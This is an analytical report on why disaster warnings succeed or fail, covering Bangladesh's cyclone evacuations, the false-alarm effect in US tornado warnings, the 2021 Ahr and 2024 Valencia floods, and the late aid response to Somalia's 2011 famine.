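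Geography probably explains a good part of it. *Assessing Risks from Cyclones for Human Lives and Livelihoods* divides the coast into a western zone with mangrove forest, a central zone of shifting islands and a higher eastern zone. Sidr came ashore at the edge of the western forest, the Sundarbans, and wrecked almost a third of it. The forest slows wind and water, and few people live there. But ADRC, the Asian Disaster Reduction Center in Japan, places Sidr's landfall close to that of the 1970 cyclone, so the two storms' paths may have been similar.

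Buildings have improved too. Alam interviewed 362 heads of household aged 59 and over who lived within three kilometres of the sea. The share in single-storey brick or part-brick houses had risen from 3% to 17%, and the share in straw and bamboo huts had fallen from 41% to 11%. The average distance to a shelter had fallen from four kilometres to about one over three decades. Many people now go to a neighbour's brick house, a mosque or a hotel. Rising incomes pay for brick houses, which save lives even when nobody issues a warning, although families still need to know when to go next door. It is less clear how much embankments help. The government began building them in the 1960s to keep salt water off the fields, but many were in ruins by 2007.

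The best evidence for the value of warnings comes from Char Khali, a village in Patuakhali district where no volunteer or official issued one as Sidr approached. Most residents were too poor to own a radio, and nobody went to the cyclone shelter at the centre of the village. Of its 1,043 people, 74 died. Paul thinks an early warning could have saved most of them. This is only one village, but it shows that a shelter may be useless without a warning. Before the May 1997 cyclone struck, ADRC reports, a million people reached shelters, and it credits their evacuation for the low death toll. Warnings and shelters work together, so there is no sensible way to divide the lives saved between them.

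### Why people stayed home before Sidr

The government started warning of Sidr five days ahead and ordered evacuation about 27 hours before landfall. Three months after the cyclone, Paul's team interviewed 257 heads of household in 13 badly hit villages. Volunteers had been by far the most important source of warnings, reaching 73% of those who heard one. Some borrowed microphones from mosques because their megaphones had no working batteries or the wind carried the sound away. Only 85 households left. The other 172 stayed, often giving more than one reason.

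| Reason for staying | Share of the 172 households |
|---|---|
| No shelter in the area | 27% |
| Shelter too far away | 20% |
| Fatalism, or earlier top-level signals with no cyclone | 20% |
| The false tsunami warning two months before | 19% |
| Went to a shelter but found it full | 17% |
| Fear of theft | 15% |
| No experience of a cyclone | 15% |
| Warning too early or incomplete | 14% |
| Doubt that the shelter would hold | 12% |
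| Confidence in their own house | 12% |
| Confidence in the embankments | 10% |

Among households within a mile of a shelter, 52% evacuated, compared with 8% of those further away. People tended to wait until the last moment, when a long walk was no longer possible. Six villagers in Pirojpur district set out only after water had entered their courtyards, and the wind and current forced them back. The 17% who found shelters full amount to about 29 households. If there had been room for them, the evacuation rate would have risen from 33% to 44%, even with no additional warnings.

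Owning cattle also kept people at home. 27% of cattle owners evacuated, compared with 40% of people without cattle. Losing a cow may ruin a poor family even if everyone survives. Alam heard the same worry about animals and theft fifteen years later.

Women had further reasons to hesitate. They were expected by custom to stay indoors, keep apart from men outside the family and look after children and the old. Shelters often had no separate room or toilet for them, and some of the people Alam interviewed had experienced or heard of harassment there. *Lived-Experience of Women's Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* reports that women made up 93% of the dead in 1991 and almost 83% in Sidr. The programme's move from one-third to one-half women volunteers should help, because women can more easily talk to other women at home, but it does not fix the lack of private toilets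 in shelters.

Trust in the warning had the strongest link with evacuation of all the factors Paul tested. Among the 94 people who trusted it, 73% evacuated, compared with 10% of the other 163. The 163 seem to include the 56 people who never heard a warning. Without them the figure is about 15%, still far below 73%. However, the interviews took place after the storm, and people who stayed home and regretted it may prefer to remember having doubted the warning.

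### The false tsunami warning

Some of those doubts obviously came from a false tsunami alarm. On 12 September 2007 a large earthquake struck off Sumatra, and Indonesia issued a tsunami warning that it later withdrew. Bangladesh left its own warning in force and more than a million people moved to safer places, but no tsunami came.

Two months later, researchers at BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, surveyed 1,800 households in Cox's Bazar that had been under the warning. *An Assessment of a Tsunami Warning in South-East Bangladesh* (Tasneem and Chaudhury, 2007) found that 70% had evacuated completely. About 75% said they would follow the next warning, and most of the others said they would wait and see. Among those who had stayed put, only about half said they would follow the next one.

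This finding is fairly consistent with Paul's, even though some of Paul's respondents blamed the same false alarm for staying at home. The 19% in Paul's table are about 33 households, or 16% of all those who had heard the Sidr warning. Both findings would make sense if the false alarm put off one household in six and left most of the others willing to go. Neither is strong evidence, because this one rests on stated intentions and Paul's on excuses given after the event.

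The authorities also handled the end of the alarm badly. Only 22% of households in the cyclone shelters went home because of a loudspeaker or broadcast announcement. Most decided for themselves or followed their neighbours. This may have caused some of the damage, since *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023) concludes that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion from research across several disciplines. Mackie distinguishes repeated false alarms from a single one.

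### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

Most of the numbers on repeated false alarms come from tornado warnings in the United States. Researchers there use the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado follows:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings)

The national figure is about 75%. If people reacted as the villagers in the fable did, almost nobody would take shelter.

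For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to act. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. If 70% of people would otherwise have acted, that would leave about 66%. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were 39% lower.

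People's own impression of how often false alarms happened had no effect on what they did, and it didn't match the true ratio, since 65% thought there were very few or none. This makes the result odd, because it is hard to see how a record that people haven't noticed could put them off. They may react to it without being able to put a number on it, or the counties may differ in some other way, which is a real danger when 804 people share only 17 county ratios. Only 11% of the households sampled took part.

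In *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. Respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, and those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted. This sample is much larger, but nearly everyone in it lived with a high false alarm ratio. The average was about 87%, and for three in ten respondents it was 100%, which left little variation in which to find an effect.

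LeClerc and Joslyn avoided the problem of comparing counties by running an experiment. They asked people to decide whether to salt roads before cold nights, with advice from a computer aid. When the aid gave 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations instead of 29 in 45, people followed it less often and trusted it less, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The effect was moderate, and Lim and colleagues point out that reducing false alarms below the usual level did not significantly improve compliance. No lives were at stake in the task, but the experiment is the cleanest evidence that false alarms can cause people to ignore advice.

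The economists Simmons and Sutter also found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the false alarm ratio was higher, after allowing for the tornadoes' strength. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to act. A cry-wolf effect probably exists, but it is much weaker than in the fable.

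Forecasters can always reduce false alarms by warning less often, but they will miss more real events. Between 2011 and 2015, the false alarm ratio for American tornado warnings fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes with a warning fell from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. For every 100 tornadoes, assuming one warning for each tornado caught, that means about 68 fewer false alarms and 17 more tornadoes without a warning. This would be worthwhile only if false alarms made people much less likely to respond to later warnings.

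The American results may not carry over to Bangladesh, because taking shelter from a tornado usually costs a few minutes in an inside room. Leaving home before a cyclone can mean a long walk, a night without food or a bed, and the risk of losing a cow. A simple rule shows why the cost matters. A household gains by leaving if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the warning is correct, L is the harm it would avoid and C is the cost of leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 100. If leaving costs 5, it is worth going even when 94% of warnings are false. If it costs 30, a false alarm ratio of 75% is enough to make staying the sensible choice.

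On this reasoning, people will put up with more false alarms if leaving is easier. Paul recommended many small shelters, one within a mile of every village, instead of a few large ones. Giving people cash before a storm may also help, though researchers in Bangladesh have tested this for floods. After 1991, builders also began to put the shelter and the killa on one site so that families could bring their animals, and Alam reports that these combined sites worked better than isolated killas.

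## Floods in Germany in 2021 and Spain in 2024: good forecasts, failed warnings

Bangladesh relies on volunteers with megaphones partly because it is poor. Germany and Spain have dense networks of weather radar and river gauges, and nearly everyone there owns a phone, yet floods killed 189 people in Germany in July 2021 and more than 230 around Valencia in October 2024. Forecasters in both countries had warned of extreme rain well before the first deaths. In Germany's Ahr valley, many people received messages that gave them little idea of what was coming. In Valencia, officials could alert every phone in the province but did not do so until the evening.

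### The Ahr valley, hour by hour

The Ahr is a small river in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate that runs through a steep valley to the Rhine. At the village of Altenahr its usual level is about 0.75 metres, and its highest level between 1946, when measurements began, and 2020 was 3.71 metres. On the evening of 14 July 2021 it rose seven metres in six hours, and in the early hours of 15 July it reached about 10 metres.

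The German Weather Service began warning of the rain on 10 July 2021, four days ahead, according to *Meteorological and Hydrological Data as a Basis for Issuing Flood Warnings* (Reinert, Klopries and Schüttrumpf, 2025). On 11 July it named 14 and 15 July as the likely days. It issued a severe weather warning on 12 July and its highest warning, for extreme weather, at 9:40 am on 13 July. The median forecast for the worst-hit areas reached 107 mm of rain in 48 hours, and weather stations there measured an average of 120 mm.

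Europe's flood warning system sent nine notices between 10 and 14 July to the state environment agency, which forecasts the Ahr. The one covering the Ahr arrived at 11:25 on the 13th, according to the agency's own account, *Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues, 2022). That was about 33 hours before houses in Altenahr stood half under water. The system is often said to have given longer notice, and The Local's *How flash floods left a trail of destruction in western Germany* (2022) dates its first warning of high flood risk in the region to 8 July. The agency gave the notices it received little weight because the European system updated only twice a day, used a coarse weather grid and had often raised false alarms.

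Forecasting the river was harder than forecasting the rain because the agency had to know which valley the rain would fall in. On the morning of 14 July, the weather service's main short-range model predicted about 40 mm of rain over the Ahr basin in twelve hours, but about 100 mm fell. The forecasts were good for western Germany as a whole but poor for the Ahr until the afternoon.

The table combines the agency's forecasts with events that Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues collected from official warnings and newspapers for *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (2023).

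| Time, 14–15 July | Forecast peak at Altenahr | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.25 m | |
| 11:17 | | The agency raises its warning for the Ahr to red |
| 15:26 | 5.19 m | The district receives its first automatic email |
| 17:17 | | The agency raises its warning to purple, the highest level |
| 18:25 | 4.06 m | A second email follows a minute later |
| 19:35 | Over 5 m | A phone app tells residents to avoid cellars and clear drains |
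| 20:30 | | Houses in Altenahr stand half under water |
| 20:43 | 6.92 m | |
| 21:26 | 6.81 m | The district receives a third email |
| 22:24 | 7.07 m | |
| 22:40 | | Houses float away |
| 23:09 | | The district declares an emergency and tells people within 50 metres of the river to leave |
| About 02:00 | | The river peaks at about 10 m |

Even the lowered forecast of 18:25 was higher than any flood in the Altenahr record. From 15:26 onwards, the district therefore had reason to move people away from the river, and it had five hours before the water was halfway up the houses. But nobody there received the information this clearly. After a flood in 2016, the agency had set up automatic emails to the district, sent whenever it expected the river to pass a level chosen by the district within five hours. In the 15:26 email, the line on the graph stopped where the peak should have been, because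 nobody had worked out how to convert the river's flow into a depth above about 5.1 metres.

Three hours later, the next email forecast a peak more than a metre lower. The weather service had cut its rain forecast, and the gauge upstream at Müsch had failed. A duty officer comparing the two emails could easily have concluded that the danger was passing. The agency meant to email districts whenever it sent a warning through the app, but a programming error stopped those emails. Berkler and colleagues consider the error unimportant because the other channels worked, though one more email with the word "purple" might have helped to offset the impression the graph gave.

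The public learned even less. The agency's standard purple message on KATWARN, the phone app, warned of flash floods and flooding within 24 hours, possible landslides and traffic disruption. It advised people to stay out of cellars and underground garages, protect riverside buildings from water and follow the news. The 19:35 message gave a water level, but its advice was much the same. People who were told to clear their drains were unlikely to expect a flood that could carry their houses away. An official quoted by The Local later said that residents "got the impression it was about heavy rain".

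By 23:09, following the instruction to leave meant walking into the flood in Altenahr. Helicopter crews rescued more than 330 people from roofs and trees. People further downstream still had time to leave, because the river did not peak at Bad Bodendorf, near the Rhine, until 04:30. But the instruction covered only a narrow strip on each bank, and the water spread much further. Twelve residents of a home for people with disabilities drowned in Sinzig, the town that includes Bad Bodendorf.

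Thieken and colleagues count 135 deaths in Rhineland-Palatinate, while Rhein-Zeitung's *Ahrtal-Flutkatastrophe* (2026) gives 136. Across the flooded area, older people made up a much larger share of the dead than of the population. A list of who lives where, which is part of risk knowledge, would have shown that the home in Sinzig was a high priority.

The district also underestimated the flood hazard. The estimate of around 3.7 metres for a 100-year flood at Altenahr was based on gauge readings, which omitted several large floods before 1946, including those of 1804 and 1910. Geographers had reconstructed these floods by 2015, but the agency added them to its statistics only after the 2021 disaster. It provisionally estimates that a flood of that size occurs roughly once in 850 years by one method and once in 500 years by another.

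### What residents understood

Between late August and mid-October 2021, Thieken's team ran an online survey in the flooded parts of two neighbouring German states. They analysed 1,315 responses, 423 from Rhineland-Palatinate and 892 from North Rhine-Westphalia. Respondents answered most questions on a scale from 1 to 6. In the table, a 1 or 2, or a 5 or 6, counts as a clear answer.

| Finding | Share | Who answered |
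|---|---|---|
| Received no warning | 29% in Rhineland-Palatinate, 35% in North Rhine-Westphalia | All 1,315 |
| Found the warning highly credible | 48% | 841 people who were warned |
| Expected severe flooding | 15% | 856 people who were warned |
| Had little or no idea how to protect themselves | 46% | People who were warned |
| Were very surprised by the size of the flood | 86% | 877 people who were warned |

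Most people who were warned believed the warning but expected much milder flooding. Only 9% of them found it clearly not credible, so disbelief was not the main problem. About two thirds of all respondents received a warning, and 15% of those expected severe flooding, so only about one respondent in ten was both warned and expecting severe flooding. The 46% figure does not mean that the other 54% knew what to do, because that group includes people who gave a middling score of 3 or 4.

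Like the surveys in Bangladesh, this one could reach only survivors, so the true share without a warning was probably higher. The researchers recruited mainly through Facebook and local newspapers, and only seven respondents were over 80, although people that age make up about 7% of the adult population and suffered badly in the flood. Angry people may have been more willing to take part, and everyone answered with hindsight. The sample also covers two whole states, many parts of which were hit much less hard than the Ahr valley.

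The answers about receiving warnings were consistent with other evidence where the researchers could check them. About 18% of residents of Ahrweiler, the district that covers the Ahr valley, had signed up for KATWARN, and about 20% of respondents there reported a warning from it. The times they gave also matched the official message. These matches give some reason to trust respondents' memories, but they can't correct for the people missing from the survey.

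Germany could have found this weakness years earlier. In surveys after the slow river floods of 2006, 2011 and 2013, only 5% to 10% of people in most affected states had received no warning. After the faster floods of 2002, 2010 and 2016, the share was usually similar to that of 2021, and after cloudbursts in cities it was often above half. The warning system therefore worked for rivers that rise over days but had been failing for fast floods since at least 2002. The failure in 2021 was harder to excuse because the weather service had forecast the rain days ahead, whereas in 2016 there was only an hour or two of notice before the storms.

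People learned more about what to do from earlier floods than from the warnings. On the six-point scale, people who had lived through one earlier flood rated their knowledge of what to do half a point higher than people who had lived through none. For people who had lived through three or more, the difference was about a point and a half. An official warning added only a third of a point compared with no warning. This is weak evidence against warnings in general, because these warnings gave poor advice. A clear instruction to go uphill might have added much more.

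Only about a third of the press reports that mentioned the warnings told readers what to do, and some of the advice was bad. One newspaper suggested keeping doors and windows shut and moving things in the cellar to higher shelves, even though a cellar is one of the worst places to be in a flash flood.

### Saying what the water will do

An impact-based warning describes what the weather will do to particular places, while an ordinary warning describes the weather itself. Few people can picture "up to 200 mm of rain". At 15:26 on 14 July, an impact-based warning for Altenahr might have read: "The Ahr may rise higher than anyone has measured. Water may fill the ground floor of houses near the river. Go to high ground before dark." The forecast of 5.19 metres and a decent map would have been enough to write it.

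Germany had flood maps, required by European law, that showed how far and how deep floods of various sizes would reach. But Reinert and colleagues explain that nobody had connected the maps to the warnings. The state published expected levels at gauges and left residents to work out what 5 metres at Altenahr meant for their own street. Most media coverage was about the amount of rain, but survey respondents rated the height and timing of the water as more important.

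A literature review that Thieken and colleagues cite found mixed evidence on whether impact-based warnings work better. These warnings also repeat every error in the forecasts they are based on. On the morning of 14 July, a map based on a forecast of 2.25 metres would have reassured almost everyone in the valley.

One way around this is to warn about what might happen as well as what probably will. At 14:00 the agency ran its river model with 20 equally likely weather forecasts, and the resulting peaks at Altenahr differed by more than 3.5 metres. Suppose, for illustration, that two of the 20 had shown water deep enough to wreck houses, a 10% chance. By the rule in the previous section, a household gains by leaving if the burden of leaving is less than a tenth of the harm it would avoid. For someone asleep on a ground floor by the river, a night on the hill is a far smaller burden than that.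 Reinert and colleagues recommend this approach for extreme floods, with warnings based on the possible harm and its probability rather than on a single forecast.

Warning of less likely floods would mean more false alarms. Some respondents complained that NINA, the most popular German warning app, had sent so many Covid-19 messages that they paid less attention to it. Parts of the region had also received heavy-rain warnings the week before, but no serious flood followed. A forecaster who warns of every 10% chance will be wrong nine times out of ten, so the messages would have to make the low probability clear.

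### Valencia, 29 October 2024

The storm that hit Valencia was a DANA, the Spanish abbreviation for a pocket of cold air high in the atmosphere that has broken away from the main flow. Over a warm Mediterranean, it can drop months of rain in a few hours. Spain's weather agency, AEMET, had warned of the storm for days and raised its alert for part of the province to red, the highest level, soon after 7:30 on the morning of the storm. The University of Valencia had acted on the forecast the evening before by cancelling the day's classes.

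For many of the people who died, though, a warning about rain was not enough. Little rain fell on the towns just south of the city. The water came from hills some way inland, down the Poyo ravine, which is dry for most of the year. Someone in one of these towns could see a dry street and conclude that the red warning had been wrong. Only upstream measurements could show the danger, and those came from the Júcar river authority, which belongs to the national government.

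Around midday the authority reported a sharp rise in the flow through the ravine, and the regional emergency centre alerted the towns along it. The flow then fell below 30 cubic metres a second soon after 16:00. At 18:43 the authority emailed the emergency centre a reading of 1,686 cubic metres a second. Twelve minutes later the gauge recorded 2,282, more than twice the estimated peak of the Ahr at Altenahr. The flood then destroyed the gauge.

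The region's emergency committee, the Cecopi, had been meeting since 17:00, with officials from the regional and national governments. Much of the discussion was about the Forata dam, on another river, which engineers feared might give way. Members also debated whether they had the legal power to tell people to stay at home, and how to word a message. At 20:11 phones across the province received an alert telling people to avoid all travel because of heavy rain. It didn't mention the ravine, or tell anyone to leave garages and go upstairs.

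Rodríguez Corchado (2026) recounts in *Dos años de la DANA* that by then many towns were already under water and many of the victims were dead. Some had gone down to underground garages to save their cars. Rodríguez Corchado puts the death toll at 233, while Barrionuevo (2026) gives 231 in *Mazón vuelve a lavarse las manos con la DANA*.

### Who could have sent the alert

In Spain the regions run civil protection unless the national interior minister takes over by declaring a national emergency, which did not happen in this case. Salomé Pradas, Valencia's regional minister for justice and the interior, was therefore in charge, and the regional emergency centre sent the alerts. It was fairly clear in law who could send the message, but the people who held that power were less clear about it. Pradas told the regional broadcaster the following week that she had learned only on the evening of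 the floods that the phone alert system existed, and later qualified the remark.

The regional government blamed the river authority for an "information blackout". The authority sent no email about the Poyo ravine between 16:13 and 18:43, while the flow grew more than fiftyfold. The national government answered that the gauge readings were on a public website throughout, that AEMET's red warning had been in force since the morning, and that the decision belonged to the region.

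Both accounts contain some truth. Emergency centre staff with hundreds of calls coming in shouldn't have to search a website for a reading that signals deadly flooding, and they probably lost valuable time because of the gap in the emails. But that gap can't explain the 88 minutes between the 18:43 email and the alert. The head of the river authority was also taking part in the committee's meeting by video, so each side could have asked the other about the ravine.

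Carlos Mazón, the regional president, spent much of the afternoon at a restaurant with a journalist and reached the committee at 20:28, after the alert had gone out. Pradas did not need his permission to send it, though a minister may well want the president present before sending an unprecedented message to a whole province. In September 2026 Mazón submitted a 66-page defence to the court. It denies that the delay caused the deaths, according to Qué!'s *Mazón niega ante el juez que el retraso del Es-Alert causara* (2026). Barrionuevo reports that Mazón also denied holding back the alert or having direct responsibility for the emergency, and pointed to Pradas. The investigating judge replied that this defence incriminates Pradas, as Diari La Veu's *La jutgessa sosté que la “tesi exculpatòria” de Mazón inculpa Pradas* (2026) reports.

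### The court cases

The Spanish judge is investigating Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, who ran the regional emergency agency. In October 2026 she found "clear indications" that the two could have prevented deaths in La Torre, a district on the southern edge of Valencia city. The errors she identified include not knowing their own powers and wording the alert badly (RTVE, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"*, 2026). She believes a message telling people to go to upper floors could have saved lives (Barrionuevo, *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso*, 2026).

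Her argument about upper floors is strong. Many people in these towns live in blocks of flats and could have reached safety by going upstairs, so a good message could have worked even with very little lead time. In the Ahr valley, however, whole houses collapsed, and going upstairs did not save everyone.

Coordination with the towns was also poor. Valencia's mayor, María José Catalá, told the judge that nobody had informed her that an alert was being prepared (Marco, 2026, *La alcaldesa de València, a la jueza de la dana*). With notice, a mayor could have sent police out with loudspeakers.

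The investigation was still open in late October 2026, two years after the flood. López and Araque Conde (2026) report in *La herida de la DANA sigue abierta dos años después* that the provincial court has largely upheld the judge's decisions. Mazón resigned as president after a year of protests but remains a member of the regional parliament, so only a higher court can investigate him. Marco (2026), in *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*, describes him as a sort of "potential suspect" in the case.

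In most German states the head of the district declares a state of emergency, and the district usually pays the resulting costs. District heads are elected politicians and are not required to have training in disaster management. Jürgen Pföhler, who headed Ahrweiler district during the 2021 flood, left a fire service official to run the operation. Prosecutors investigated him for negligent homicide but dropped the case in 2024 because they could not prove that an earlier evacuation order would have saved particular people.

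The parents of Johanna Orth, who died in the flood at 22, tried to force a prosecution. The Koblenz Higher Regional Court rejected their application in June 2026 (Express, *Eltern von Opfer (22) kämpfen vergeblich*). By July they were ready to go to the Federal Constitutional Court (Rhein-Zeitung, *Doch Konsequenzen für Pföhler?*, 2026).

In December 2026 the state government filed a separate disciplinary action against Pföhler. It wants a court to revoke the former district head's pension for breaches of duty, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nach Ahrtal-Flut*. This case may be easier to win, because the state has to show that Pföhler neglected official duties but not that fulfilling them would have saved anyone's life.

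The state government had failures too. Its interior minister, Roger Lewentz, resigned in October 2022 after a parliamentary inquiry obtained police helicopter footage from the night of the flood. The footage showed people signalling for help from houses surrounded by water, but Lewentz had maintained that the government had no clear picture of the disaster that night.

### What the two countries changed

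Germany's main technical change was cell broadcast, which it tested in December 2022 and introduced in February 2023. Before that, people had to install an app to get official warnings on their phones. Cell broadcast was an improvement, and many countries still lack it. But Spain already had it in 2024, and it saved few people there because officials used it so late.

The German survey allows a rough estimate of the effect of warning more people. If everyone had received a warning and the same 15% of recipients had expected severe flooding, the share of all respondents who were warned and expected severe flooding would have risen from 10% to 15%. If the warnings had reached no more people but had led half of the recipients to expect severe flooding, the share would have been about 33%. Phones also stop working when the power and the masts fail, as happened in much of the Ahr valley, which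 is probably why survey respondents wanted sirens at least as much as cell broadcast.

In Valencia, the clearest change is that officials no longer wait for certainty before acting. When another DANA, named Adam, struck in October 2026, the regional government sent six phone alerts and held four committee meetings, starting two days before the floods. These figures come from *La gestión de la DANA Adam subraya aun más las mentiras* (2026), an article in El Plural, a left-leaning outlet that uses them to attack Mazón. Four people died in that storm, but the alerts may not explain the low number, since the 2024 and 2026 storms were not equally severe.

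The two disasters exposed different weaknesses. On the Ahr, the messages about cellars and drains did not tell people what the flood would do to their street or give them useful instructions, so sending them earlier would not have emptied the houses in Altenahr. The district also acted late, declaring an emergency almost six hours after the state had issued its highest warning. In Valencia, nobody with the power to send an alert decided to do so in time, and better wording would not have helped the people who died before the message arrived.

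In the German state of Saxony, a state of emergency follows automatically when a flood forecast passes the highest warning level, so officials don't have to decide whether to declare one. If Ahrweiler had tied its declaration to the purple warning in the same way, it would have declared an emergency at 17:17, more than three hours before houses in Altenahr were half under water. Thieken and colleagues caution that nobody has yet properly evaluated such rules. Even with an automatic rule, somebody still has to write the evacuation message, street by street, before the river rises.

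## Somalia's 2011 famine: warnings that governments and donors did not act on

Warnings of famine in Somalia began in 2010, eleven months before the United Nations declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011. The crisis killed about 258,000 people, according to the best available estimate. The people who had to act on the warnings mostly worked in donor capitals and aid agency headquarters. They had months to decide, while the officials who delayed Valencia's alert had hours and were in the same province as the flood.

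### Eleven months of warnings

Two organisations watched for famine in Somalia: the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), funded by the US government, and the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Both track rainfall, harvests, malnutrition and the movement of hungry people. Bailey (2012) reports in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* that they produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors between August 2010 and the famine declaration.

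The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) quotes the first warning, which predicted poor rains because of La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to East Africa. Most of the later dates in the table come from ENN's *Dangerous delay in responding to Horn of Africa early warnings of drought*, a summary of Oxfam and Save the Children's *A Dangerous Delay* (2012), in which the charities criticise their own slowness as well as others'.

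| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET forecasts poor rains | |
| November 2010 | Forecasters become more certain that the October–December rains will be poor | The UN appeals for $530 million for Somalia |
| December 2010 | A regional working group calls for "preemptive action" | Some agencies start small programmes |
| March 2011 | FEWS NET warns of local famine in the south if the next rains fail | |
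| May 2011 | The rains fail again | Agencies begin to expand their work |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine | Donors have given $309 million |
| 20 August 2011 | | Donors have given $625 million |

Bailey found that funding stayed below the level of recent years until famine was declared. In the month after the declaration, donors gave $316 million, more than in the previous seven months combined.

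The UN's appeal had not risen either. The UN had based it on surveys from September 2010, before the rains failed, and on how much work agencies thought they could do in Somalia. It did not fully revise the appeal until the end of July 2011, when it raised the figure to over $1 billion. A donor who read the appeal but not the bulletins would not have known that conditions were getting worse.

Australia also gave most of its money after famine was declared. The Australian foreign ministry's *Evaluation of Australia's response to the Horn of Africa humanitarian crisis, 2011* lists two grants for Somalia before the declaration, $3 million in March and about $1.2 million in June. Together they made up about 7% of the $61 million Australia eventually gave Somalia. Australian staff in Nairobi and Canberra had noticed the deterioration early in 2011 and tried to get more funding.

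A famine declaration is a very late signal for donors to act on, because hunger must already be killing many people before one is made. ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* gives the thresholds: at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger kills two people in every 10,000 each day. In a region of a million people, that is 200 deaths a day.

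### How many people died

Somalia had no systematic register of deaths. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, therefore estimated the number of excess deaths, meaning those above what would have occurred without the crisis:

excess deaths = (death rate in the crisis − baseline death rate) × population × time

They divided the population into 42 groups by region and way of life and worked month by month. For some months they had surveys in which interviewers asked households about recent births and deaths. For the rest they used a statistical model, built from 205 surveys, that predicted the death rate from factors such as fighting, epidemics, the presence of aid and how much grain a day's wage would buy. They got the baseline by running the same model as if food had stayed affordable and the epidemics linked to malnutrition had not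 happened.

The crisis caused an estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, with a range of 244,000 to 273,000. About half of those who died were children under five. In Lower Shabelle, the worst-hit region, the crisis killed 9% of the population and almost 18% of young children.

The range is too narrow because it assumes that the method used to estimate the baseline death rate is correct. Two other methods, in which Checchi and Robinson had less confidence, produced higher baselines and death tolls as low as 143,000. FEWS NET and FSNAU commissioned the study and had some interest in showing that the disaster they had warned of was severe, but the researchers published their data and code, and even 143,000 deaths would be a catastrophe. The total includes the effects of war, high food prices and drought, so it is not the number of people whom earlier aid would have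 saved.

FSNAU reported that excess deaths peaked at 30,000 a month. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The death rate reached about 2.5 per 10,000 people a day, against a baseline of 0.5 to 0.8, in a population of about 5.6 million, which works out at around 31,000 excess deaths a month. Excess deaths began in October 2010 and passed 20,000 a month in May 2011, so there were more than 40,000 in May and June alone, before the UN declared famine.

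### Why officials waited

Bailey interviewed 30 people from donor governments, aid agencies and warning organisations. The main reason they gave for the delay was that officials had more to lose by acting early than by acting late. "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line," one agency worker told Bailey. An official who releases money for a famine that never comes is clearly to blame for wasting it, while the blame for a famine that does come is spread across many governments, none of which could have prevented it alone. It is also hard to prove that early aid worked, because when it does, no famine happens.

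Aid agencies had a similar problem internally. Staff in the region saw the warnings, but headquarters decided whether to respond, and in some agencies it was unclear who at headquarters was supposed to decide. Staff forwarded a bulletin by email and felt they had done their duty. Some agencies kept no record of decisions, so nobody could find out later who had failed to make one. In one agency, local staff were slow to raise the alarm because they feared going over budget.

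Politicians were partly waiting for television coverage before they acted. One charity worker recalled failing to persuade a reporter to visit Niger before its 2010 food crisis because there was no "dead cattle and cracked earth" to film. In another emergency, after the cameras had arrived, a minister's office asked staff to find "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon". However, in the statistical studies that Bailey cites, foreign policy usually mattered more than news coverage. Donors were slow to help Ethiopia in 2000, when its war with Eritrea annoyed them, and much quicker in 2003, when it had become an ally against terrorism.

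In Somalia, counter-terrorism policy reduced aid. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, controlled the areas where famine developed. US law made it a crime to have financial dealings with the group, and aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies ended up with it. Funding for south and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mostly because the United States withdrew. The US government partly relaxed its rules after the famine declaration. Some people suspect that donors deliberately held back aid to weaken al-Shabaab. Bailey calls this suspicion troubling but unproven.

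Donors also had more respectable reasons to hesitate. Somalia had received dire warnings for years without a famine, and one aid worker said that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". DFAT adds that donors expected a good harvest in early 2010 and money from relatives abroad to carry people through. The warnings could also have been more useful. One donor told Bailey that FEWS NET's February warning was "not useful to unlock resources", and another interviewee said that donors cared only about total mortality. The bulletins described the hazard better than its consequences, like the German flood messages that gave rainfall in millimetres. But deaths are hard to forecast, so a donor that insists on a death toll before paying can always justify waiting.

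### Would earlier money have been enough?

*The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) lists five conditions for a timely response: agencies must have money, be present in the area, have permission to reach people, have enough staff and supplies, and be safe from prosecution. In Somalia there were problems with all five.

The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, left south and central Somalia in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and evidence that armed groups were taking its food. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. Other agencies made no plans to fill the gap, and many managed their projects remotely from Nairobi. Al-Shabaab reportedly also taxed farmers and stopped people from leaving the worst areas. On this evidence, a donor that doubled its budget in January 2011 would have found few organisations able to spend the money and could have expected some of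 it to go to fighters.

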